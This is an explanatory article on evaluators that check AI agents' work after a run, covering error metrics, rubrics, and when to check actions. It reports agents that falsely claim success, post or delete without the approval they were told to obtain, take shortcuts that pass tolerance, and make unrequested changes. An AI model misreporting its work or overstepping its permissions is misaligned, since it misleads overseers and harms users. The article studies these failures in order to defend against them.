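# Evaluators that check an AI agent's work after each run and call in a person when it has failed

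## What a post-execution evaluator is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. A post-execution evaluator is a separate program, model or agent that runs after the agent has stopped and judges from evidence whether the task succeeded. It is meant to catch failed work before anyone relies on it, and to pass failed or doubtful cases to a person. Researchers have measured such evaluators mostly on agents that operate browsers and desktop computers. They have published much less on what happens after a person takes over.

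Suppose a clerk asks a browser agent to move a customer's booking from Tuesday to Thursday in a company portal. The agent logs in, opens the booking's edit form and picks Thursday from the calendar. The form now shows the new date, so the agent stops and reports that the booking is on Thursday. But the agent never pressed the Save button further down the page, so the portal still holds the booking for Tuesday.

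This is one *run*, a single attempt by the agent at a single task, from the instruction to the point where it stops. The *recording* is whatever the operator keeps of the run, which can include the actions, the tool results, the screenshots, the agent's stated reasoning and its final message. Research papers usually call it a trajectory or a trace. Here the recording contains a screenshot with Thursday in the date field and a final message that agrees with it, and a hurried reader would pass the run because of those two. The failure shows in a missing click in the list of actions and, more decisively, in the date in the portal's database. *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop software environments for training and testing agents, is motivated by the same problem, that many conditions of success are part of the application's state and do not appear in screenshots.

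### Why the agent's report needs checking

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks where a database supplies the true outcome, agents designed to give an explicit completion signal falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate (79%) in the paper's runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and its reasoning tended to rationalise completion instead of verifying it. Easier tasks, which are common in routine office work, also had higher rates because agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

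Developers have begun to measure overclaiming in their own models, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lists several of these audits. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (the published test reports) of its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, also reports that models overclaim.

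The agent's final message is still useful because it contains the claims the evaluator should test. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioner guide on hamel.dev, gives the example of an agent that cancels an order. The tester should check that the agent chose the cancellation tool, passed the right order number, received a successful response, and changed the order's status before telling the user it was cancelled. The guide adds that a technically valid action can still be wrong if the user never approved it.

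### What makes the evaluator separate and flexible

The evaluator runs separately from the agent, as its own process with its own prompt, and starts after the run ends. It has its own context (the text and images the model works from), so it does not inherit the agent's assumptions about what happened earlier in the run. It also has its own permissions, which can be narrower than the agent's because an evaluator that only checks whether the portal saved a booking does not need permission to edit it.

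*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a strict separation between an agent that writes software, the builder, and the verifier that checks its work. The verifier works in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. It writes its first tests from the specification before it can access the finished program, and later gets read-only access. The experiment also compares a verifier that runs on the same model as the builder with one that runs on a different model. Even in a fresh context, a verifier on the same model may misread a sentence in the same way the builder did.

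Some products separate the evaluator less thoroughly. Browser Use, which makes an open-source toolkit for browser agents, put its LLM judge (a language model prompted to give a verdict on a run) inside the agent's own code. The judge still has its own task, and according to Browser Use's *our browser agent evaluation system*, it runs after the agent returns "done" and can therefore also validate runs in regular use.

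An evaluator's flexibility depends on how its checks are chosen. A coded check, such as a query that reads one date from one database table, works well for the booking but can't verify a corrected invoice address. An LLM judge can take its criteria in plain language, so the operator can describe a new kind of task without writing a new test. An evaluator agent goes further and chooses its own checks. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the evaluator starts after the attempt has ended and can use whatever sources remain, such as the recording, a frozen snapshot of the machine or the live state of the system. It runs one check, uses the result to choose the next, and continues until it has settled the essential requirements or used up its inspection budget. It then answers success, fail or, if the evidence does not support a verdict, abstain.

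However, a model that interprets criteria can misinterpret them, and an evaluator agent can look in the wrong place. A coded check gives the same answer each time on the same data, and an engineer can read the code to see exactly what it tests.

### Self-checks, guardrails and benchmarks

A browser agent already checks some of its own work. *What are browser agents?* (Upton, 2026), a guide from Asteroid, which sells such agents, describes a loop in which the agent reads the page, acts and checks the result. This catches many small slips while the agent can still fix them. But the agent checks its work in the same context in which it did it, so an agent that has mistaken a filled-in form for a saved one will probably make the same mistake when it looks again.

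Guardrails are checks that run before or during an action and can block it. Asteroid's *How do we control AI agents?* describes "supervisors" that examine each tool call before it executes and then allow it, reject it or escalate it to a person. A guardrail can stop a forbidden payment, but it would not have helped with the booking, because the problem there was that an action never took place.

Benchmark scoring before release uses much of the same methods for a different purpose. A developer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks, often with known answers, and compares its average score with the previous version's. An evaluator of live runs must judge a single run, such as one booking, usually without a reference answer and early enough for someone to fix any problem. The two uses overlap in practice. CSIRO's *Agent Evaluator*, a design pattern from Australia's national research agency,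 covers assessment at both design time and runtime, though it works by preparing test cases for the agent.

### Origins in 2024

Two papers from early 2024 developed the use of a general model to judge whole runs of web agents. One of them, *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), introduced an agent for live websites and scored it on 643 tasks across 15 sites. The team considered the answers stable for only 22.3% of these tasks, so most could not be scored against an answer key, and human judging would not scale. The team therefore gave the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and asked it whether the run had succeeded. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with the human verdict 75.3% of the time when it had only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it had all of them.

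Under its instructions, the judge should believe a screenshot over the agent's answer if the two conflict, but believe the answer if it contains something that the screenshots do not show. The second rule is tolerable for looking up facts on public websites, which is what most of the tasks involved, but it is backwards for an agent that edits records. In the booking example, no screenshot shows whether the portal saved the change, so the judge would accept the agent's word for it.

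In the same paper, He and colleagues had three models judge runs by agents built on each of the three. Claude 3 Opus put the success rate of its own runs at 61.6%, while GPT-4V and GPT-4o put the rate for those runs at 52.8% and 55.4%. GPT-4V and GPT-4o also rated their own runs higher than the other judges did, by smaller margins. All three models are old and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the result is a reason to try a different model for the evaluator than for the agent.

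Three months later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, in which they asked whether one general evaluator could replace handwritten tests. WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, has 812 tasks, each with a handwritten test. In most experiments the evaluator received the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot. The researchers tried GPT-4V directly and a two-step design in which one model described the screenshot in words and another reasoned from the description. Excluding a weaker open model used as a baseline, these evaluators agreed with WebArena's tests on 74.4% to 82.1% of tasks. On Android phone tasks they agreed with human judges in 89.8% to 92.9% of cases.

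Pan and colleagues then had the agent reflect on each run that the evaluator marked as a failure and try again, for up to three rounds. With the GPT-4V evaluator, this raised the agent's success rate by 29% in relative terms, from a base of roughly 15%. The verdicts went to the agent, not to a person, although the researchers wrote that they hoped their work would "supplement, rather than supplant, human efforts".

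### How Asteroid describes its evaluations

Asteroid's posts are a vendor's account of its own product, but they are among the more detailed descriptions of how working browser agents are evaluated. *After Browser Agent Version 47, You Need an Eval* (Diacono, 2025) describes an agent that handled sensitive personal information every day in a customer's complex booking system. By version 47, the team could no longer tell whether its changes were improving anything.

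Diacono considers computer-use models too unreliable at evaluating their own work. Asteroid instead has several other models examine a run's screenshots, the agent's reasoning and the outcome. He calls these evaluations "offline" and reports that using more than one judge helps catch subtler failures. For human reviewers, the company built an interface that lines up the video, screenshots and agent's messages after the run, so they can review a 30-minute run in about a minute. He would also rather an agent stop and report that it could not finish, so that a person can step in, than quietly enter the wrong patient data.

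Diacono describes both a separate evaluator and human help, but no mechanism for sending a run to a person based on the evaluator's verdict. In his account, a person steps in because the agent itself has given up. He also gives no error rates for the evaluators.

Other Asteroid material leaves the same gap. In *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, an interview with Asplund, Mlcoch says the company's first product was human supervision for agents, which escalated when an agent needed help with permissions or credentials. He adds that AI agents being developed for insurance escalate to the broker, who fills in what is missing. Upton describes a "third state" between full autonomy and manual work, in which the agent pauses at a checkpoint, a reviewer settles the unclear point, and the agent resumes. All of these interventions happen before the run ends. A copy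 of Asteroid's launch text for the start-up investor Y Combinator lists both evaluation of every execution and escalation for manual review, but as separate features.

Mlcoch (2026), in *The process of building 5000 browser agents*, recommends that each agent return one of two to ten explicit outcome labels, such as "form_submitted" or "login_failed". He reports over 100,000 executions in a month and success rates above 90% for well-built workflows. The labels are a clear improvement on knowing only whether the software crashed, but they are still the agent's own report, and he does not explain how the company established that a run had succeeded.

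### Missed failures, false alarms and kappa

An evaluator makes an error when it passes a run that failed (a missed failure) or flags a run that was good (a false alarm). To count these errors, somebody has to establish the true outcome of each run by other means, normally by having people label a sample. The table shows an invented example of 100 runs, 80 good and 20 failed.

| | Good runs | Failed runs | Total |
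|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes the run | 70 | 2 (missed failures) | 72 |
| Evaluator flags the run | 10 (false alarms) | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The denominator of each error rate is the total of its own column. The false-alarm rate is 10 out of 80 good runs, or 12.5%. The missed-failure rate is 2 out of 20 failed runs, or 10%. The evaluator agrees with the human labels on 70 good runs and 18 failed runs, or 88% of the 100 runs.

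Precision and recall are calculated from the same table, separately for each verdict. Precision is the share of the evaluator's flags or passes that are correct, and recall is the share of runs that should have been flagged or passed that were. For flags, precision is 18 out of 28 (64%) and recall is 18 out of 20 (90%). For passes, precision is 70 out of 72 (97%) and recall is 70 out of 80 (87.5%). A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which verdict it refers to.

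Agreement alone can flatter an evaluator. A program that passed every run without looking would agree with the labels 80% of the time here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The human labels pass 80% of the runs and the evaluator passes 72%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a run 57.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.72) and both would fail it 5.6% of the time (0.20 × 0.28), which makes 63.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

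κ = (0.88 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that passes everything scores 0.

Kappa and precision both depend on how often the agent fails. If the same evaluator, with the same two error rates, checks an agent that fails in only 40 of 1,000 runs, it flags 36 of the failed runs and 120 of the 960 good ones. Fewer than a quarter of its flags are now correct, and kappa falls to about 0.32. Operators should expect this drop when their agent improves. If an evaluator can abstain, the table needs another row for abstentions, because leaving them out of the count rewards the evaluator for abstaining on hard runs.

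In papers on verifiers, "success" is the positive verdict, so a "false positive" is a missed failure and a "false negative" is a false alarm. Readers who know the terms from medical tests or burglar alarms will expect the reverse. Diacono uses "false positive" in a third sense, for an agent that wrongly judges its own run a success.

Which error does more harm depends on what happens after the verdict. In a preliminary study, Pan and colleagues found that false alarms did more damage in their retry loop, because the agent had to repeat a task it had already completed and nearly always failed the second time. When a flag goes to a person, a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, while a missed failure leaves the wrong date in the portal and the run recorded as a success. Missed failures are then usually worse, at least until reviewers get so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

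In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the WebVoyager judge, now running on GPT-4o, against human labels on two sets of runs. In the first set, 140 runs labelled in-house at Microsoft, it passed 45% of the failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.31. In the second, 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it passed 60% of the failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.13. In 2024, He and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.70 for their judge. The two studies used different tasks, agents and labelling rules, so the drop shows that a judge's results on one set of runs are a poor guide to its results on another, not that the judge has got worse.

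Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 helped only partly. The same judge then passed just 10% of the failed runs in the first set, but its false alarms rose from 24% to 44% of good runs. The researchers' own Universal Verifier, also on GPT-5.2, passed 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, with false-alarm rates of 32% and 31%. Its kappas were 0.64 and 0.58, while pairs of human annotators on the second set had kappas between 0.53 and 0.57. At its error rates from the first set, the verifier would pass almost none of the failures among the 100 runs in the table, and would send a reviewer about 20 failed runs and 26 good ones.

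## Deciding which checks can wait until the run has ended

Even an evaluator that missed no failures would report them only after the agent had acted. That delay hardly matters for the unsaved booking if somebody corrects the date before Tuesday, but it matters a great deal for a payment to the wrong account. Operators therefore have to decide when to check each action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes three times to check. A check before the run can reject a bad plan, but it needs the complete plan. A check of each action during the run works for plans that the agent makes as it goes, but it can't cover actions that the agent has not yet proposed. A check of the finished run covers everything, but it can't prevent harm done along the way.

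### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

In September 2025, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a framework that bases this decision on three factors. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo the failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent with predefined tools and a set workflow has narrow affordances, while one that picks and chains its own tools, or remembers things between sessions, has wide ones, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade. High stakes, irreversible actions and wide affordances each increase the need for real-time controls.

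The framework is about how much detection an agent needs, and it leaves the placing of individual checks to the operator. One procedure that follows from it is:

1. List everything the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, including actions that the task does not call for.
2. For each action, write down who would bear the cost of a mistake, how someone would undo it, and for how long that would remain possible.
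3. Put a check before any action whose harm would be serious and hard to undo.
4. Check during the run wherever an early mistake would multiply, for example where the agent edits 400 records on the basis of one column heading.
5. Leave the rest until the end, provided that the verdict, and any correction, will come before anyone relies on the result.

The table uses this procedure to place the checks for four actions. Partnership on AI rates content creation and scheduling as low-stakes, and communications and financial transactions as irreversible.

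| Action | Stakes and reversibility | Check before the action | Check after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a text | Low stakes; the user can discard it | None | Facts, completeness, tone |
| Changing a calendar entry | Low stakes; usually reversible | None, if the change notifies nobody | Date and time in the saved entry |
| Sending a message | Stakes depend on the content; irreversible | Recipient, text, attachments | Whether the message went out, and only once |
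| Transferring money | High stakes; irreversible | Payee, amount, approval | Whether exactly one payment left the account |

The calendar entry is the least clear case of the four. Its owner can move it back, but many calendars email the other participants when an entry changes, and nobody can unsend those emails. An operator who wants to leave this check until the end should switch off the notifications or treat the change as a message. The agent's permissions can also move an action from one row to another. If the agent that drafts a text can also send from the user's mailbox, it may misread an instruction and send the draft. Removing that permission takes less work than checking for its misuse.

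*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is stricter about small changes. It lets an agent read without approval, but recommends one reviewer for low-risk writes and tighter approval for payments, deletions and external messages. A person would therefore approve the calendar change beforehand, which seems excessive for an entry that its owner can move back in seconds. The guidance also warns that reviewing every action leads people to approve without looking. Two of its other recommendations apply more widely. Fixed rules should decide how much approval an action needs, because hostile text on a web page could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as harmless. If no reviewer answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

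A model can check an action before the agent takes it, without involving a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system in which a language model turns a written policy into questions before the run. During the run, a second model answers those questions only when the agent proposes to write something or to hand off, which means transferring the user to a person or telling the user that nothing more can be done. The agent receives feedback on a flagged proposal and can revise it up to a fixed number of times.

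### Three arrangements for a check at the end

Once an operator has decided that a check can wait, there is still the question of what happens to the result in the meantime.

The operator can release the agent's answer immediately and run the evaluator in the background. Flowable's *Evaluators*, documentation for a business process automation platform, describes this setup. When the agent finishes, the platform records its answer and returns it to whoever asked. A background job then gives the evaluator the answer and the prompts that produced it. The evaluator records a pass or a fail, a reason and sometimes a score. A failing verdict does not change the returned answer. If the evaluator crashes, the platform retries the job and eventually sets it aside for inspection, without affecting the original run.

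Checking after the run doesn't delay the user, but it helps with that run only if somebody sees the verdict and steps in before the user relies on the answer. Flowable suggests using the results for dashboards, for alerts when the pass rate drops, and for deciding whether to release a new version, all of which protect later users. In an example from Flowable's *Agent evaluators*, a team scores every reply its agent drafts to customers and notices a dip in the pass rate after switching to a newer model. If the team sends the replies immediately, some customers will already have received the bad ones. Flowable's evaluators also receive only the prompts and the output by default, so they would probably pass the unsaved booking.

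Letting an agent act first and judging the outcome later goes back at least to *GoEX* (2024), which called it "post-facto validation" and had people do the judging. The paper proposed two safeguards: a way to undo actions and a limit on the damage they could do. It noted that undoing actions is feasible in a file system or database where the operator has full access, but may not be in an email service such as Gmail. Leaving checks until the run has ended is reasonable when these safeguards are in place, but risky otherwise.

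Alternatively, the operator can withhold the agent's final message, document or analysis from the people who would use it until the evaluator has judged the run. The software releases the result if the run passes and sends it to a person if the run fails or the evaluator abstains. Flowable's output guardrails act at this point, since they determine whether an answer goes through.

If results are held until they are checked, every run waits for the evaluator, and every flagged run also waits for a reviewer. Rosset and colleagues' verifier flagged nearly a third of good runs, all of which would have to wait for a reviewer. Holding results prevents harm from relying on a bad one, such as a clerk wrongly telling the customer that the booking is on Thursday, but it doesn't undo changes the agent has already made, such as sending a payment. It therefore suits reports, drafts and analyses, where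 the result is the run's only effect.

The most protective option is to let the agent work on a copy and commit its changes only after the work passes its checks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for agents working with files and software tools. The prototype intercepts each tool call and applies writes and deletions to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent also reads from this copy, so only the agent sees its changes. The prototype holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which sources. At the end of the run, it checks the copy, the outbox and those records together. If they pass, it moves the changes into the real workspace and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards both.

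Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable alone, but the summary may carry the secret into the message. In tests on 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent caused the harm every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the harm had occurred. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it targets, so the result does not show how much it would stop elsewhere. Its rules cover secrets, permissions and mass deletions but do not check whether the user got what they asked for, so an operator would have to add an outcome evaluator at the same point.

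The delay is harder to estimate. Nobody else can use the agent's changes until the whole task has passed, and a person may have to approve some of them. Chen and colleagues report that tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, not counting the wait for approval. That is strange for a system that adds work, and operators should not count on a speedup. Cordon also copies the workspace before it runs a command, which takes longer for larger workspaces.

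The condition that triggers a rollback matters as much as having one. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores the earlier state whenever a command fails to execute, so a command that runs without error but writes the wrong date would count as a success. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) uses a more useful condition, making changes permanent only if the run satisfies the task's requirements. Otherwise the system reverses the changes or compensates for them, as a shop does when it refunds a charge it cannot cancel.

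Working on a copy rarely suits browser agents, because other companies' portals seldom offer one. Cordon blocks actions that it cannot stage, or records them as having crossed its boundary. The closest equivalent in a browser is to have the agent fill in the form and stop before submitting it, or save it as a draft if the portal allows that. Some tasks require an action to take effect during the run. For example, an agent that has to ask a hotel about availability and act on the reply must send its question before it can continue.

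### The case that afterwards is too late

Partnership on AI argues that an agent's actions cause incidents directly, so operators should monitor and intervene while the agent acts. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that small early errors compound during a run, and that finding them only at the end narrows or removes the chance to intervene. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, support the same position with a case from Meta. In their telling, an internal agent exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. (Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report, so these are not independent voices.)

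The original report, by Jyoti Mann for The Information, describes a less direct chain of events. A Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent had done nothing beyond posting a response.

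An employee, not the agent, triggered the exposure by acting on the agent's post. The two hours are how long the access lasted, not how long it took anyone to judge the run. Requiring approval before posting would probably have prevented the incident. An evaluator that started after the post might also have helped, but only if it had found the error and someone had removed the post before the employee read it. Real-time monitoring would have had to flag the post itself as dangerous, because the agent took no later step that monitoring could have caught.

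Another incident at Meta is better evidence for the objection. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment there, asked an OpenClaw agent to recommend which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting them anyway. A check after the run would have come too late to prevent the deletions. But Yue noticed the problem as it happened and still could not stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. Detecting a failure in real time is only useful if there is a way to stop the agent. Blocking the delete tool in software would have been safer than relying on an instruction in the prompt.

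### What a later check can see

The main reply to the objection is that some failures do not exist until the run is over, such as the booking that the agent never saved. Passi and Singh observed a subtler case in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result fell within the accepted tolerance, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

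Passi and Singh consider real-time monitoring even harder for people than auditing, because a live observer has to interpret the same large amount of information while the agent keeps working. A live observer might still have spotted the missing step, but an evaluator that starts after the run can read it as a whole, query the database and follow up on anything odd.

Cost has been another argument for waiting. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent itself. In the same study, much cheaper monitors that look for unusual patterns in the steps detected 71% of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5%. The agents ran on small or older models, so the rate may differ for current ones. The cost argument is also getting weaker. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy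 violations, whose extra computing cost fell from 23% to about 1% after the company put a light check on all traffic and used the expensive analysis only on what that check flagged. Those classifiers look for forbidden content, not failed tasks, but operators could try the same two-stage design.

Checking after the run is too late when the harm happens before the verdict and nobody can reverse it. In five workflows that Chen and colleagues tested, existing monitors identified the problem correctly, but only after the effect had left the system. It is also too late when people or other programs use a result within seconds, even if the result would have been easy to correct.

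The extra evidence also does not guarantee a correct verdict. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a test passes if it does not cover the damaged part of a file, that a reviewing model may overlook a subtle error, and that people cannot audit every action of a fast agent. The paper favors refusing any action that software cannot verify in advance. This blocks some valid actions, but the agent can retry those. The approach is convincing for the shell commands and file edits the paper covers, because a program can often check whether they are valid. It is less useful for an email to a customer, because a program can verify the address but not whether the text answers the customer's question.

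## Writing down what counts as a correct outcome

An evaluator can judge whether an email answers a customer's question only if somebody has decided what the answer must contain. That decision belongs in a rubric, the written list of criteria the evaluator uses to judge a run. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their verifier's gain in agreement with human labels to better rubrics alone, although they call this evidence anecdotal. They also found that later stages of checking could not easily repair a faulty rubric.

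### From an instruction to criteria

Suppose the clerk from the booking example gives a fuller instruction: "Move Ms Okafor's booking from Tuesday to Thursday and note that she needs step-free access. If Thursday is full, keep Tuesday and tell me the next free day." One possible rubric is:

| Criterion | Kind | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The portal holds the booking for Thursday | Required end state | Thursday has space |
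| The booking is still on Tuesday, and the agent reports the next free day | Required end state | Thursday is full |
| The booking carries the note about step-free access | Required end state | Always |
| The agent changed no other booking and created no duplicate | Forbidden effect | Always |
| The final message gives the time of the new booking | Optional | Thursday has space |

*VeriCUA* uses a model to write its rubrics, and the prompts for that model contain rules that people can use too. A criterion should describe what must be true at the end, whatever route the agent took, and cover one checkable fact. Quantities are exact, so "take one video" means exactly one new video. In one test case, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one, and both simpler evaluators in the comparison passed the run. To count new items, an evaluator needs a record of what was there before,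 so on Android tasks VeriCUA records the application's storage before the run starts. For the booking portal, a copy of Ms Okafor's bookings from before the run would let the evaluator identify new ones.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, has a similar rule that criteria should be "outcome-grounded, not method-grounded". This works for most office tasks, but sometimes the order of the steps matters. If an agent reads out appointment details over the phone and only then checks who is calling, the calendar may be correct, but the agent has already disclosed the details to an unverified caller. The rubric should list disclosure before verification as a forbidden effect, along with opening pages that the agent had no right to see.

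Nobody can list every forbidden effect in advance. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that added a coolant sensor to a shopping cart when its task was only to compare two retailers' delivery times for it. Their verifier therefore searches each run separately for lasting changes that the user did not request, and adds a criterion for any it finds. A general criterion, such as the one in the fourth row of the table, prompts the evaluator to look for such changes.

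VeriCUA marks each requirement as hard or soft. A run succeeds only if the evidence supports every hard requirement, however well it does on the soft ones. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which covers agents that write software, instead gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and combines the results into one score. A combined score is useful for comparing several attempts at the same problem, but it is risky for checking a single booking because a run can score high overall and still fail an essential requirement.

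Making every requirement mandatory can also cause an evaluator to reject successful runs. In tests, VeriCUA recognised a smaller share of successful runs as the number of hard requirements rose, because evidence may be missing for any one of them. A concrete question helps the evaluator separate real failures from trivial ones. Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent revise their verifier's prompts, and one of its changes was to ask whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, with a list of faults that never matter. This removed more than ten false alarms, and they found it more effective than a general instruction to be reasonable about minor issues.

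### Faults in rubrics and how to fix them

Operators with many kinds of task will probably have a model draft their rubrics, and models tend to add requirements that nobody asked for. *RubricBench* (2026) compared 732 criteria written by models with 574 written by people. It found that 17.9% of the models' criteria received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human ones.

Rosset and colleagues call such inventions "phantom criteria". In one of their examples, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An early rubric also demanded ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent provided none of these and failed with 5 points out of 9. Without the three phantom criteria, the same run passed with 5 out of 6. To fix the problem, they told the model to derive every criterion from what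 the task requires and forbade grading on anything else.

A second fault is penalizing one mistake several times. If the first criterion is to identify the right neighbourhood and the next is to search for hotels there, an agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong loses points on both, however well it searched. Rosset and colleagues avoid this by grading each criterion on the basis of what the agent had available at that step. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and then find his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The final answer was still wrong, so this leniency should apply only to the score for how well the agent worked.

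The third fault comes from writing the criteria after seeing the run. When Rosset and colleagues had one model call both write the rubric and score the run, the model wrote criteria that were lenient enough for the agent to meet or that described what the agent had done. They now generate the rubric from the task alone and score the run in a separate step.

Criteria that apply only under certain conditions need particular care. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, or to be told if there were no such flights. The rubric gave four points for the price, but only if the flights existed. They did, and the agent earned one of the four points, for a total of 10 out of 13. If there had been no flights, the criterion would have been dropped, and the same points on the other criteria would have made 9 out of 9. The verifier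 uses the screenshots to determine whether the condition held. Otherwise, an agent asked to move a booking to Thursday if there was space could wrongly report that Thursday was full and lose no points for failing to move it.

Removing criteria can go too far. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a rubric omitted an essential criterion, so a factual error went unchecked, or worded one so loosely that a wrong answer passed. A criterion can also test something similar to what the user asked for but not the same. The agent that revised Rosset and colleagues' prompts added a rule against this, with the example that the number of people who work remotely is not the number of remote job postings.

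Researchers disagree about how far to trust rubrics written by models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, warns that a bad rubric may do more harm than no rubric. It also cites evidence that rubrics are consistent within one model but differ so much between models that a rubric written by one shouldn't be applied with all the others. Rosset and colleagues report more reassuring results. When six other OpenAI models scored runs using rubrics from GPT-5.2, they agreed with human outcome labels about as well as they did with their own rubrics, or better. The largest drop in kappa was 0.02. But all of these models come from one developer, so rubrics may still transfer poorly between models from different developers.

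Even with identical prompts, the kappa of Rosset and colleagues' verifier varied between 0.64 and 0.71, which they attribute to the model writing different rubrics each time. VeriCUA reduces this variation by drafting two or three rubrics and merging them. For a daily task, such as changing a booking, it seems better for a person to correct one rubric and for the evaluator to reuse it.

### Writing from the task alone or inspecting the application first

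VeriCUA explores the application before writing its requirements, which breaks Rosset and colleagues' rule that the rubric should come from the task alone. It does this because an instruction rarely explains how the application works. For example, a request to save a note does not specify which folder holds saved notes or which screen shows that the note was kept. A model that has to guess may require a file that the application never creates, and would then mark a successful run as failed.

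*Agentic Rubrics* reports the same problem in software projects, where criteria written from the problem statement alone can miss a project's own interfaces and conventions. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) adds that some criteria require knowledge their text doesn't include, or access to details that a text copy or image loses, such as spreadsheet formulas.

Writing the criteria from the task alone keeps the agent's behaviour from shaping the standard, while inspecting first prevents false assumptions about the software. VeriCUA tries to get both benefits by allowing only hard requirements that the instruction justifies and using the inspection only to explain terms and suggest where to look. If the inspection finds a folder, for example, the evaluator can look for the note there, but a note saved somewhere else can still pass.

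This protection is weaker when VeriCUA has only a recording, because the context it inspects then includes the agent's own steps and screenshots, the same material that biased Rosset and colleagues' early rubrics. Neither team has compared the two orders while keeping everything else the same, so how much bias remains is unknown.

The rubric writer can usually inspect the portal as it was before the run, or use a test account, and finish the criteria before anyone opens the recording. *Agentic Rubrics* does roughly this, with one agent exploring the code and writing the rubric before a separate LLM judge grades proposed changes against it. The rubric writer can also note where to find the evidence for each criterion, as long as the evaluator does not treat these notes as extra requirements.

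### The process score and the outcome verdict

A rubric can answer two questions, whether the user got what they wanted and how well the agent worked. Rosset and colleagues answer them separately. The outcome verdict is a yes or no to the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The process score runs from 0 to 1:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

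For Ms Okafor's booking, the calculation might look like this, on a Thursday with space:

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right booking | 3 | 3 |
| Change the date to Thursday and save it | 3 | 3 |
| Add the note about step-free access | 2 | 0 |
| Report the next free day if Thursday is full | 2 | Not applicable |

The agent earned 6 of the 8 applicable points, a score of 0.75. Counting the last criterion, which covers a problem that never arose, would have lowered the score to 0.60. The outcome verdict is a failure because the clerk asked for the note, and without it Ms Okafor may arrive to find stairs. If the note had been optional, the run would have been a success with the same score, so no cut-off on the score can replace the verdict.

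The two measures differ most clearly when something blocks the agent. In Rosset and colleagues' example, a shopping agent finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. It has no credentials and reports the obstacle. It receives the full process score of 1.0, but the outcome is a failure because the user has nothing in the cart. If the agent had got the right result from another source, the run would have succeeded on both measures.

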